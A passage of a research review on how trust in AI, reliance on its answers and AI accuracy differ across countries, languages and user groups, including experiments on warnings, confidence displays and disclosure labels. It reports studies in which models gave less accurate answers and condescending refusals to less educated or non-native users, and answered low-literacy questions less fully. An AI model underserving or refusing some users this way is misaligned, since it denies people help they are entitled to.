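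This conclusion rests mainly on one experiment, by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), the only one of the six studies in which the researchers deliberately introduced AI errors. After the errors, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler (2024), greater risk affected stated trust more than reliance. The other four studies did not directly measure changes in reliance.

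Trust ratings and acceptance rates use different scales, so it is hard to say what change in reliance would match a one-point fall in trust. The right amount of reliance also depends on how well people would do without the AI. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone, and an AI system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. They have good reason to trust the system less, but unless they can tell which of its answers are wrong, they should still follow it every time. So steady reliance after an error is not always overreliance. Fike and colleagues found no formal analysis of calibration in any of the six studies.

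### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in ten countries that tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. The 3,500 participants each chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for four or five minutes, in their own language, about everyday topics such as food. All of them knew they were talking to an AI.

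In the first experiment, 1,100 people rated how human the chatbot seemed, from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 4.0 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.3 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, people most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

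The researchers used these answers to design the second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each person talked to one of four versions of a chatbot, which combined two designs with two levels of sociability. One design had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style, while the other had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and varying reply speeds. With each design, the chatbot was either factual or warm, with empathy and friendly follow-up questions. The table shows how much more human each version seemed than the plainest one, in points on the five-point scale.

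| | Factual | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like design | Baseline | +0.18 |
| Humanlike design | +0.20 | +0.39 |

The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a trust game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. For example, someone who sent 60 points would keep 40, and the AI would receive 180. The person would finish with 130 points if the AI returned 90, but only 40 if it returned nothing.

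Across the six countries, people sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference larger than 0.2 in either direction. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either. But people sent the most humanlike chatbot more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

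Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust failed to rise because the humanlike chatbot seemed no more competent or intelligent than the plain one. This is plausible, but the trust game is a poor test of reliance on advice. Sending points shows that a person expects the AI to be generous, not necessarily accurate. Participants also knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, which was a good reason to send few, however human it seemed. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so a game designed for two humans may not work the same way with an AI.

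The results also come from short, low-stakes conversations. The researchers acknowledge that humanlike design might affect people differently when they are asking for medical advice or are in a crisis.

### When a difference between countries is real

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also looked at each country separately. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust and made people more likely to see the AI as a friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner lowered both. The researchers conclude that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture, and that AI governance "must move beyond universalist approaches". But they call their country results exploratory and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about individual countries.

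To show that an effect depends on country, researchers need an interaction test, which checks whether one factor changes the effect of another. For example, in the table above, humanlike design alone added 0.20 points to how human the chatbot seemed, and warmth alone added 0.18. If neither effect depended on the other, the two together would add 0.38. They added 0.39, so there is no sign of an interaction between design and warmth.

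The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose that researchers test a humanlike chatbot in two countries, with 100 people in each condition, and measure its effect on trust in standard deviations. For one country, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28

The difference between two countries' effects involves four groups of people instead of two, so its margin is wider:

1.96 × √(4/100) = 0.39

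| | Effect on trust | Margin of error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | +0.30 | ±0.28 | Yes |
| Country B | +0.20 | ±0.28 | No |
| Difference between A and B | 0.10 | ±0.39 | No |

Humanlike design has similar estimated effects on trust in countries A and B, but only the effect in country A is statistically significant. The data are compatible with identical effects, or even a larger one in country B. The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that the effects differ, though it might be reported as humanlike design raising trust in country A but not in country B.

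Schimmelpfennig and colleagues make this mistake when comparing ratings of how human the chatbot seemed. The most humanlike version was rated significantly higher than the plainest one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. They treat this as evidence that the effect varies between countries. But each condition had only about 100 people per country, and they report no interaction test in the main text.

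The contrast between Brazil and Japan is stronger evidence, because the effects went in opposite directions. With 100 people per condition, an effect has to be at least 0.28 to be significant. If the same version of the chatbot significantly raised trust in Brazil and significantly lowered it in Japan, the two effects would differ by at least 0.56, well above the 0.39 margin. But the version that lowered trust in Japan may not be the one that raised it in Brazil.

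The researchers also had many chances to find a striking result, because they compared three versions of the chatbot with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. Even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five would be significant by chance. These false results can cluster in one country, because all three versions there are compared with the same baseline group. If the 100 Brazilians in that group happened to be unusually distrustful, every other version of the chatbot would seem to raise trust in Brazil. A single test of whether the effect varies across all six countries would guard against picking out the most extreme pair of countries after seeing the results.

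The difference between Brazil and Japan, if it is real, is in what people said. The researchers don't describe a matching change in the trust game in either country. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, in casual conversation, making a chatbot more humanlike does not generally make people trust it much more. This is a reason to doubt that humanlike design always causes overtrust, but it is not enough to justify different rules for different countries.

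Adapting safeguards to individual countries would require much larger experiments. Suppose people in two countries accept 50% of wrong answers, and a warning lowers this to 40% in one country and 30% in the other. If each person saw one wrong answer, researchers would need about 1,500 people per country to have an 80% chance of detecting that the warning works better in the second country. That is nearly four times as many as the second chatbot experiment had in each country.

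### Different baselines, similar reactions

Countries can differ in how much they trust AI but react the same way when the AI changes. For example, a new feature might raise average trust by half a point both in a country where it was 3 and in one where it was 4.

*COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found a similar pattern. The researchers used an AI model to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by calling the user "my dear", claiming to have emotions or mentioning a sister. Then 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria each read ten conversations and rated the chatbots.

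Baseline ratings differed considerably between countries. One rating measured cognitive trust, the willingness to rely on the chatbot for information and as a teammate. It was 0.29 points higher in India than in the United States, and 0.54 points higher in Nigeria, after the researchers controlled for factors such as age and self-rated AI expertise. Companionship behaviour lowered cognitive trust by only 0.04 points on average, and reactions to this behaviour did not differ significantly between the four countries.

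Response style may explain some of the baseline difference, but it should matter less for reactions, which compare ratings within one country.

The four countries may have reacted differently even though the study found no significant difference between them. When the average effect is only 0.04 points, a study could easily miss a country where it is twice as large or zero. The participants also read other people's conversations, and someone who finds "my dear" off-putting in a transcript might like it in their own chat. As with the trust game, the ratings don't show whether anyone would accept a wrong answer.

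Reactions did differ by gender within the United States. In a separate sample of 628 Americans, companionship behaviour lowered the chatbot's likability by 0.14 points less among men than among women. Anthis and colleagues tested this difference directly, which is stronger evidence than finding a significant effect in women and a non-significant one in men. But the difference is small, and this was one of many tests.

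### An AI from a rival country

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) used an equivalence test to study whether Americans resist arguments from a Chinese AI. This kind of test can show that two effects are similar by checking whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen size. In April 2026, 403 adults debated a chatbot for three rounds, either about government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers introduced the chatbot to some participants as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". In both cases it was GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

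Before the debate, participants had less trust in the benevolence and integrity of the model labelled Chinese, by 0.26 standard deviations, but equal trust in its competence. The debate then moved opinions from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, where 100 is full agreement with the AI's side. The label did not significantly affect this shift, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more.

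Lower trust in an AI's motives therefore gave people little protection against its arguments. However, a difference of 0.28 is slightly larger than the gap in trust, so the test doesn't quite rule out an equally large gap in persuasion. The ten-point shift may also overstate how persuasive the AI was. Everyone started on the opposite side from the AI, so random variation in their answers would tend to move the average towards the AI's side, and no comparison group skipped the debate. This problem would affect both labels equally.

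In the experiment, Americans' distrust of a foreign AI had little effect on how far it persuaded them. Because the experiment varied the AI's supposed nationality but not the participants', it doesn't show whether Americans are easier or harder to persuade than people elsewhere.

### Managers in seven countries

Some evidence suggests that reliance varies with national culture. Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell gave 172 managers from seven countries written scenarios about strategic decisions. According to *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* (2026), an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), managers relied more on AI advice in culturally "tight" countries, which have clear rules and strong social norms. In those countries, government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further.

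This result could explain why a country's reliance might differ from its stated trust. A manager in a tight culture might follow AI advice because they are expected to, whatever they personally think of it. But the managers' decisions were hypothetical, with no real money at risk. The sample also averaged only about 25 managers per country, so the margin of error for a typical country's average would be about 0.4 standard deviations.

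The small number of countries is a bigger problem, because tightness is a property of a country and the study therefore has only seven values to compare. If researchers compared only the seven national averages, a correlation would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant. Tight countries may also differ from loose ones in income, industry or the AI tools available. The result also doesn't distinguish reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice.

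### From stated trust to overreliance

A population's stated trust is weak evidence of how many wrong answers its people accept. None of the cross-country experiments in this section measured both stated trust and acceptance of wrong answers in each country. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment included wrong advice, but it focused on people's background in AI. People in high-trust countries may overrely on AI more, but nobody has shown it, and the evidence from moral advice and from debates with a "Chinese" AI suggests that any link may be weak.

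Even a moderate link between stated trust and reliance would be of limited use for targeting safeguards. Suppose people's stated trust had a correlation of 0.3 with the share of wrong AI answers they accept, and both followed a bell curve. A safeguard for the more trusting half of the population would then reach about 60% of the people whose overreliance is above the median, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen half. Targeting by country would probably reach fewer of them than targeting by individual trust, because trust varies so much within each country.

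Stated trust may be more useful for predicting how many people use AI at all, since people who use it more tend to trust it more. The number of users affects the total harm from wrong answers. Suppose that 80% of adults in one country use AI and accept 30% of its wrong answers, while 40% of adults in another use it and accept 50%. If every user gets ten wrong answers a year, users in the first country accept 240 wrong answers per 100 adults, compared with 200 in the second, despite their lower rate of overreliance.

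Researchers could test directly whether stated trust predicts reliance by first asking people in each country how much they trust AI. They would then give everyone the same questions with AI answers, some of them wrong, and record how many right and wrong answers each person accepts. The wrong answers would need to be equally hard to spot in every language, or the results would mix differences between people with differences between translations.

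## Where AI accuracy differs by language and user

Two populations can rely on AI to the same degree and still act on very different numbers of mistakes, because the AI may be less accurate for one of them. Suppose that both accept 90% of all answers, right or wrong, but the system is right 95% of the time for population A and 80% of the time for population B. For every 1,000 answers:

| | Population A | Population B |
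|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 950 | 800 |
| Wrong answers given | 50 | 200 |
| Right answers rejected | 95 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 180 |

People in population B accept four times as many wrong answers as people in population A, although a survey might find that both trust AI equally. Populations with the same level of trust can therefore need different warnings. If a warning made people reject a third of the wrong answers they would otherwise accept, without affecting right ones, it would prevent 15 mistakes in population A and 60 in population B, while interrupting both the same number of times.

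Populations can also be right to trust AI to different degrees. Suppose an AI gives each of two populations 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong for population A and 200 are wrong for population B. Checking an answer takes one minute and reveals any mistake, while acting on a wrong answer wastes ten minutes. Checking every answer would take each population 1,000 minutes, but it would save population A only 500 minutes and population B 2,000. Only population B should therefore check everything, and its members would be right to tell a survey that they don't trust AI.

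### How far the language gap has narrowed

Language is the best-documented reason that AI accuracy differs between users. Models learn mostly from written text, and far more of it is in English than in languages such as Yoruba or Zulu.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each Claude model's score in 14 other languages as a percentage of its English score. The scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The table compares the page's figures from October 2025 and November 2026. The last column applies these figures to the example above, assuming that each model is right 95% of the time in English and that users accept 90% of all answers. In English, they would accept 45 wrong answers per 1,000.

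| Model | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba | Wrong answers accepted in Yoruba, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025 page) | 98.0% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 225 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model (2025 page) | 94.6% | 64.7% | 46.1% | 506 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 page) | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model (2026 page) | 98.1% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 156 |

For the strongest model on each page, the shortfall in Yoruba fell from 21% to under 2%. The comparison is approximate because the two pages used different versions of the test, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Small models, which cost less to run, still do much worse in Yoruba than in English. Even Fable 5.2's small shortfall would raise the number of accepted mistakes by more than a quarter, because it makes so few mistakes in English that a few more are a large proportional increase.

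On medical questions, too, accuracy varies less between languages for the leading models than for the rest. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on questions in nine languages, after medical experts had reviewed every translation. On questions with fixed answers, five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. The gap was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. Three models specialised for medicine still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

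These averages may understate the gap for speakers of Swahili and Zulu, because the models did about as well in Thai as in Chinese. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu.

Some measured gaps between languages come from flaws in the tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of how translation errors and scoring details distort such comparisons, initially found that GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English. A lack of French training text can't plausibly explain this, especially as the models did well in Russian. In *HealMed*, replacing machine translations with expert-reviewed ones changed Zulu scores by an average of 5.8 points, up or down. That is larger than the whole gap for any of the five proprietary models, so a small gap on a machine-translated test means little.

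In other cases, accuracy barely differs between languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. Accuracy in English ranged from 0.2 points lower than in Persian, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 2.5 points higher, for Grok 4. But the models often got a question right in one language and wrong in the other, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

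Multiple-choice tests may also miss weaknesses in longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. On one set of tasks, the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English but 36.9 in Spanish, a very well-resourced language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 for translation quality with well-resourced languages but scored 75.4 with African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Mistakes can build up along a sequence, so these scores exaggerate the problem for someone who asks a single question.

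A country's level of trust doesn't show which of these gaps its people face. Nigeria had the highest trust of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey, but a Nigerian who asks a small model questions in Yoruba may have good reason to check the answers more often than one who asks the same model in English.

### Worse answers for some users

Answer quality can also differ between people who use the same language. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024) placed short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. On science questions, the differences were smaller, and for GPT-4 the effect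 of education was not statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and many of these refusals were condescending.

No one appears to have repeated this experiment directly on the leading models of 2026. The closest test is *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which put 60 low-risk health questions, worded in many ways in English and Chinese, to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some versions used medical terms and clear structure, while others used the less technical language of someone with low health literacy.

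The models answered every question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But answers to the less technical questions left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. The effect of language varied between models, with no general disadvantage for Chinese.

This suggests that the problem with leading models may now be incomplete answers more than wrong answers or refusals, although harder questions might still lead to errors. Counts of overreliance would miss this harm because they include only cases where users accept wrong answers, and an incomplete answer can still be accurate.

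Smaller open models still show differences in accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told Llama 3.3 70B that the user was, for example, a teenager, a Hindu or unemployed. Accuracy on the misconception questions varied by up to 3.8 points across 18 such identities. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity distinguished true answers from false ones about equally well whatever the identity. The model therefore still contained the information needed for a right answer, and the stated identity affected what it wrote.

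Models also tend to give better responses to more fluent requests, at least for writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used an AI model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the translations to 34 open models. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rise in response quality of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.21 points. However, one of the aspects with the largest effects was content, which covers how fully the writer develops their ideas, and a vague request would probably get a worse response even in perfect English.

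### Confidence wording across languages

People often can't check an answer themselves, so they may go by how sure it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how often confident answers are wrong and how readily people follow them in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 MMLU questions in each of five languages and told the models to express confidence or doubt. Native or advanced speakers then rated how confident GPT-4o's phrases sounded, from "I think" to "I am 100% sure".

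In a separate experiment, 45 bilingual people for each language pair saw difficult trivia questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. These are the results for GPT-4o's strongly worded answers:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
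| Share that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Chance that one is both wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

In Mandarin, 18% of the strongly worded answers were wrong, but the second experiment did not include Mandarin. The last row is the product of the two above it. This assumes people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones, which is reasonable here because participants never saw the answers themselves.

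The last row doesn't account for how often the model used strong wording, which matters when comparing Japanese, the riskiest language in that row, with the others. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. In Japanese, 59% of its answers had weak wording, so at most 41% had strong wording. Per 1,000 answers, people would therefore rely on about 31 strongly worded mistakes in English, 51 in German and at most 48 in Japanese. Japanese users would also rely on some mistakes in weakly worded answers, and participants relied on such answers more often in Japanese than in English.

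The same bilingual participants relied on AI more in Japanese than in English. A safeguard could account for this difference if it were based on the language of the conversation rather than the user's nationality.

Other research suggests that readers in different languages also disagree about how much certainty a phrase conveys. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked seven to ten speakers of each of seven languages how sure an AI seemed to be of its answers. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the most doubtful answers than other speakers did, and Japanese speakers saw less in the most certain answers.

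This doesn't necessarily contradict the greater reliance on strong wording in Japanese, since a person can judge an answer to be less than certain and still act on it. The two studies also used different phrases, and the newer one had very small groups of readers. Either way, a designer can't assume a translated phrase will have the same effect as the original.

Having models state their confidence in percentages instead of words would avoid translation problems, but the percentages may be wrong. When Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models, stated percentages matched accuracy less well than verbal expressions did. Across all methods, confidence matched accuracy best in English, although the difference from French was not significant.

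In African languages, a model's confidence may barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested open models in 16 of these languages. When a right answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, a model's stated confidence was higher for the right one 71% of the time in English but only 54% of the time in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance. Displaying that confidence would give a Yoruba speaker almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

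Proprietary models may also express doubt differently across languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter post about research that Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that Claude tends to challenge users' assumptions in English, but in Indonesian it carries out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. If so, Indonesian users get less warning of possible mistakes even when the model is equally accurate in both languages.

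### Fixing the system or warning its users

One objection to unequal warnings is that developers should fix the system instead, so that nobody is interrupted more often because of the language they speak. The example at the start of this section supports this. Raising accuracy for population B from 80% to 95% would cut the number of accepted mistakes from 180 to 45 and increase the number of accepted right answers from 720 to 855. To reduce accepted mistakes by as much, a warning would have to lower acceptance of wrong answers from 90% to 22.5% without affecting acceptance of right ones, and it would not add any right answers.

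Some fixes are already available. A company could use a larger model for Yoruba. Switching from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 would reduce accepted mistakes from 156 to 58 per 1,000 under the assumptions in the table of Claude models, but it would cost more. Zhang and colleagues reduced differences between user identities by an average of 77% by removing irrelevant personal details from a question before the model answered it. Warning less educated users to be careful would be a poor substitute, since the system can ignore their education when it is irrelevant.

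Other fixes achieve much less. On one safety test, instructing models not to consider identity increased the differences. Xu and colleagues told models to keep the medical content the same however the user phrased the question, but this reduced the loss of information by only about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. In Grimbly's study, translating African-language questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, after adjusting for the questions' difficulty in English.

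People need protection while a gap in accuracy remains, but warnings based on a model's confidence work worst where they are most needed. Grimbly calculated that if a model declined the questions it was least sure of, so that it made mistakes no more often in African languages than in English, it could answer an average of 7.6% of questions in those languages. Correcting the confidence figures to match average accuracy did not help, because it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence.

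A simpler warning could give the system's measured accuracy in the user's language, such as "about one answer in five is wrong in Zulu". This would help people decide how much to check, though it wouldn't identify the wrong answers. The developer would have to measure accuracy separately for each language and model, and update the warning when the system improved. For example, a warning based on Claude Opus 4's results in Yoruba would greatly exaggerate the risk of using Fable 5.2.

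## What warnings, confidence displays and forced pauses do to different users

Telling people that one answer in five is wrong may just make them accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. Other measures, such as a link to the passage that supports a claim, can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. These two kinds of measure affect people who are already wary very differently.

### Lowering reliance or improving judgement

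Suppose that a trusting user and a wary user are equally good at spotting wrong answers. To both, right answers look more plausible than wrong ones by one standard deviation on average, but some wrong answers look more plausible than some right ones. Each user accepts every answer whose plausibility is above a certain threshold. The trusting user has a low threshold and accepts 98% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, while the wary user has a high threshold and accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones.

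A general warning might raise both users' thresholds by half a standard deviation. A link to supporting evidence might leave the thresholds alone, but make right answers look a quarter of a standard deviation more plausible and wrong answers a quarter less. If the system gives 100 answers and 90 are right, the effects are:

| | Trusting user | Wary user |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: right answers lost | 4.0 | 17.2 |
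| Warning: wrong answers avoided | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Evidence: right answers gained | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| Evidence: wrong answers avoided | 0.7 | 0.5 |

People who become stricter first reject the answers they had barely accepted. The trusting user's barely accepted answers look poor and many are wrong, while the wary user's look fairly good and nearly all are right. The warning therefore makes the trusting user reject fewer than three right answers for each mistake avoided, and the wary user about 19. The evidence harms neither user, and it helps the wary user more, who had been rejecting so many right answers.

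As users get warier, the total harm from a warning eventually shrinks, because someone who already rejects almost all of an AI's answers has few correct ones left to reject. But the number of correct answers lost for each mistake avoided keeps rising.

### General warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer that asked users to verify the information, since the chatbot might not know their full situation. About 400 Americans answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers made sure half of the advice was wrong.

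The experiment compared the disclaimer with plain advice and two other designs. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer on the logic questions.

| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 52% | 38% | 14 |
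| Reasoning without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the researchers' index, which divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Cautious users tend to score higher on this index. In the example of the two equally skilled users, the trusting user would score about 1.2 and the wary one about 3. But caution alone can't explain the disclaimer's result, because people who saw it followed right advice at least as often as before.

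This is surprising, since the same sentence appeared under every answer and didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to think harder. But the benefit did not carry over to the estimation task, where the disclaimer made people less likely to adopt the AI's estimate in full when it was worse than their own (from 32% to 21%). Full adoption also fell when the AI's estimate was better (from 47% to 39%), but that drop was not statistically significant.

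Participants also saw the disclaimer only a few times. The researchers expect people to start ignoring a constant warning, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms. People who used chatbots more often had a better opinion of the advice but did not rely on it differently.

A warning about one task could also affect how much people trust the AI on other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. People adjusted their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. They also carried some of this belief into the next task. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three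 or four points higher.

The experiment suggests that a warning about an AI's travel planning could make people too wary of its grammar advice, although it did not test warnings. People who were generally more inclined to trust automation also started with higher expectations. Since beliefs change slowly, this difference could last for some time.

### Labels that disclose AI use

Labels on AI-generated content, which some laws require, identify its source but don't indicate whether it is accurate. Much of the research is about trust in the person who used the AI rather than trust in the AI's answers.

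*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from communication and data analysis to art, and the people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a sense that using AI makes the work less legitimate. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss.

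Schilke and Reimann combined their experiments and found that the loss of trust from disclosing AI use was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. It may therefore be smaller in countries where more people trust AI. In an article for the University of Arizona, they add that people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves, so keeping quiet is also risky.

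These experiments don't show that readers who trust a colleague less for using AI check the colleague's report more carefully, though they might. Other research finds that disclosing AI use has little effect on behaviour. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two trust games with real money in which people mostly did not trust their partners less when they disclosed that AI had helped with their messages. The paper also cites earlier research in which labelling advice as AI-generated did not significantly change whether people followed it. One possible reason is that people already expect others to use AI.

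AI labels on news and videos have mixed effects. *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic, but did not directly affect trust in them or willingness to share them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) concludes that only some disclosures lower readers' trust in news. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review, found only ten studies of disclosure, and few separated the effect of the label from the effect of knowing who or what wrote the article.

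A small experiment suggests that the best AI label may depend on the user. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed social media posts to 60 high school students in Henan, China. Each student saw posts with no AI label, a simple label or a more detailed one. The simple label raised trust in AI accounts that replied to posts, but lowered trust in news with AI-generated images. Light internet users benefited most from simple labels, while heavy users benefited more from detailed ones. But only about 20 students saw each version, so splitting them by internet use leaves about ten per group. The disclosure experiments that Lucau and colleagues reviewed used only American, Dutch and British participants.

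### Confidence displays

A confidence display lets people accept high-confidence answers and check the others. This works only if the displayed confidence is higher when the system is right.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy and when it doesn't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, with its confidence described in Italian as high, moderate or low, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Its confidence was well calibrated on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), badly calibrated on seven (the reverse) and moderate on five.

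People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from their first answers when the AI's displayed confidence was well calibrated, but by only two when it was miscalibrated. The next table shows why, using two ratios. The first column measures automation bias: how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by how often they kept it. The second covers people whose first answer was wrong and divides how often they failed to benefit from right advice by how often they benefited. A ratio above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

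| Stated confidence | Giving up a right answer | Not using right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People tended to follow confident advice and reject unconfident advice, so their success depended on whether the confidence label was right. This approach would have worked on only eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, about as well as a coin toss. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the label was wrong, because they rated advice with well-calibrated confidence as slightly more useful (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09). If they did, it didn't protect them from being misled. The AI's level of confidence affected the ratings more than calibration did (2.48 for high confidence, compared with 1.87 for low).

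The 20-point gain doesn't show how much a confidence display would help in practice. Every group had one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the advice. No real system can show high confidence only when it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives ten answers 90% confidence each, about one of them will be wrong, and its displayed confidence will be the same as the others'. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the good result for moderate confidence may be due to the five puzzles that had it.

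Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence in words because people disagree about what percentages mean. One earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), Americans looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that explained its suggestions. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone.

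The red highlighting in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* is also a confidence display, because it marked words GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, but it worked more like a general warning. At the rates in the first experiment's table, someone who disagreed with 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right, would avoid about two mistakes with highlighting but miss about 13 right answers. The loss of right answers was not statistically significant, so it may be smaller. People also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. A word can have a low probability just because the same answer could be worded differently, which may explain why the highlighting did not help more.

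Some researchers have proposed making an AI seem more confident than it is. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which this sometimes improved people's accuracy. It could help wary users, who reject too many right answers. But it would also make wrong answers more convincing, and Fregosi and colleagues warn against it where mistakes are serious. They did not compare how different groups responded to displays of confidence, but they note that people from different cultures may interpret them differently.

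### Hedged wording

People tend to assume that an AI is sure unless its answer includes a hedge such as "I think it's". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that Americans relied heavily on AI answers whether confidence was stated or only implied. The paper traces models' overconfidence to training on ratings from people who were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers even more than on those that express strong confidence.

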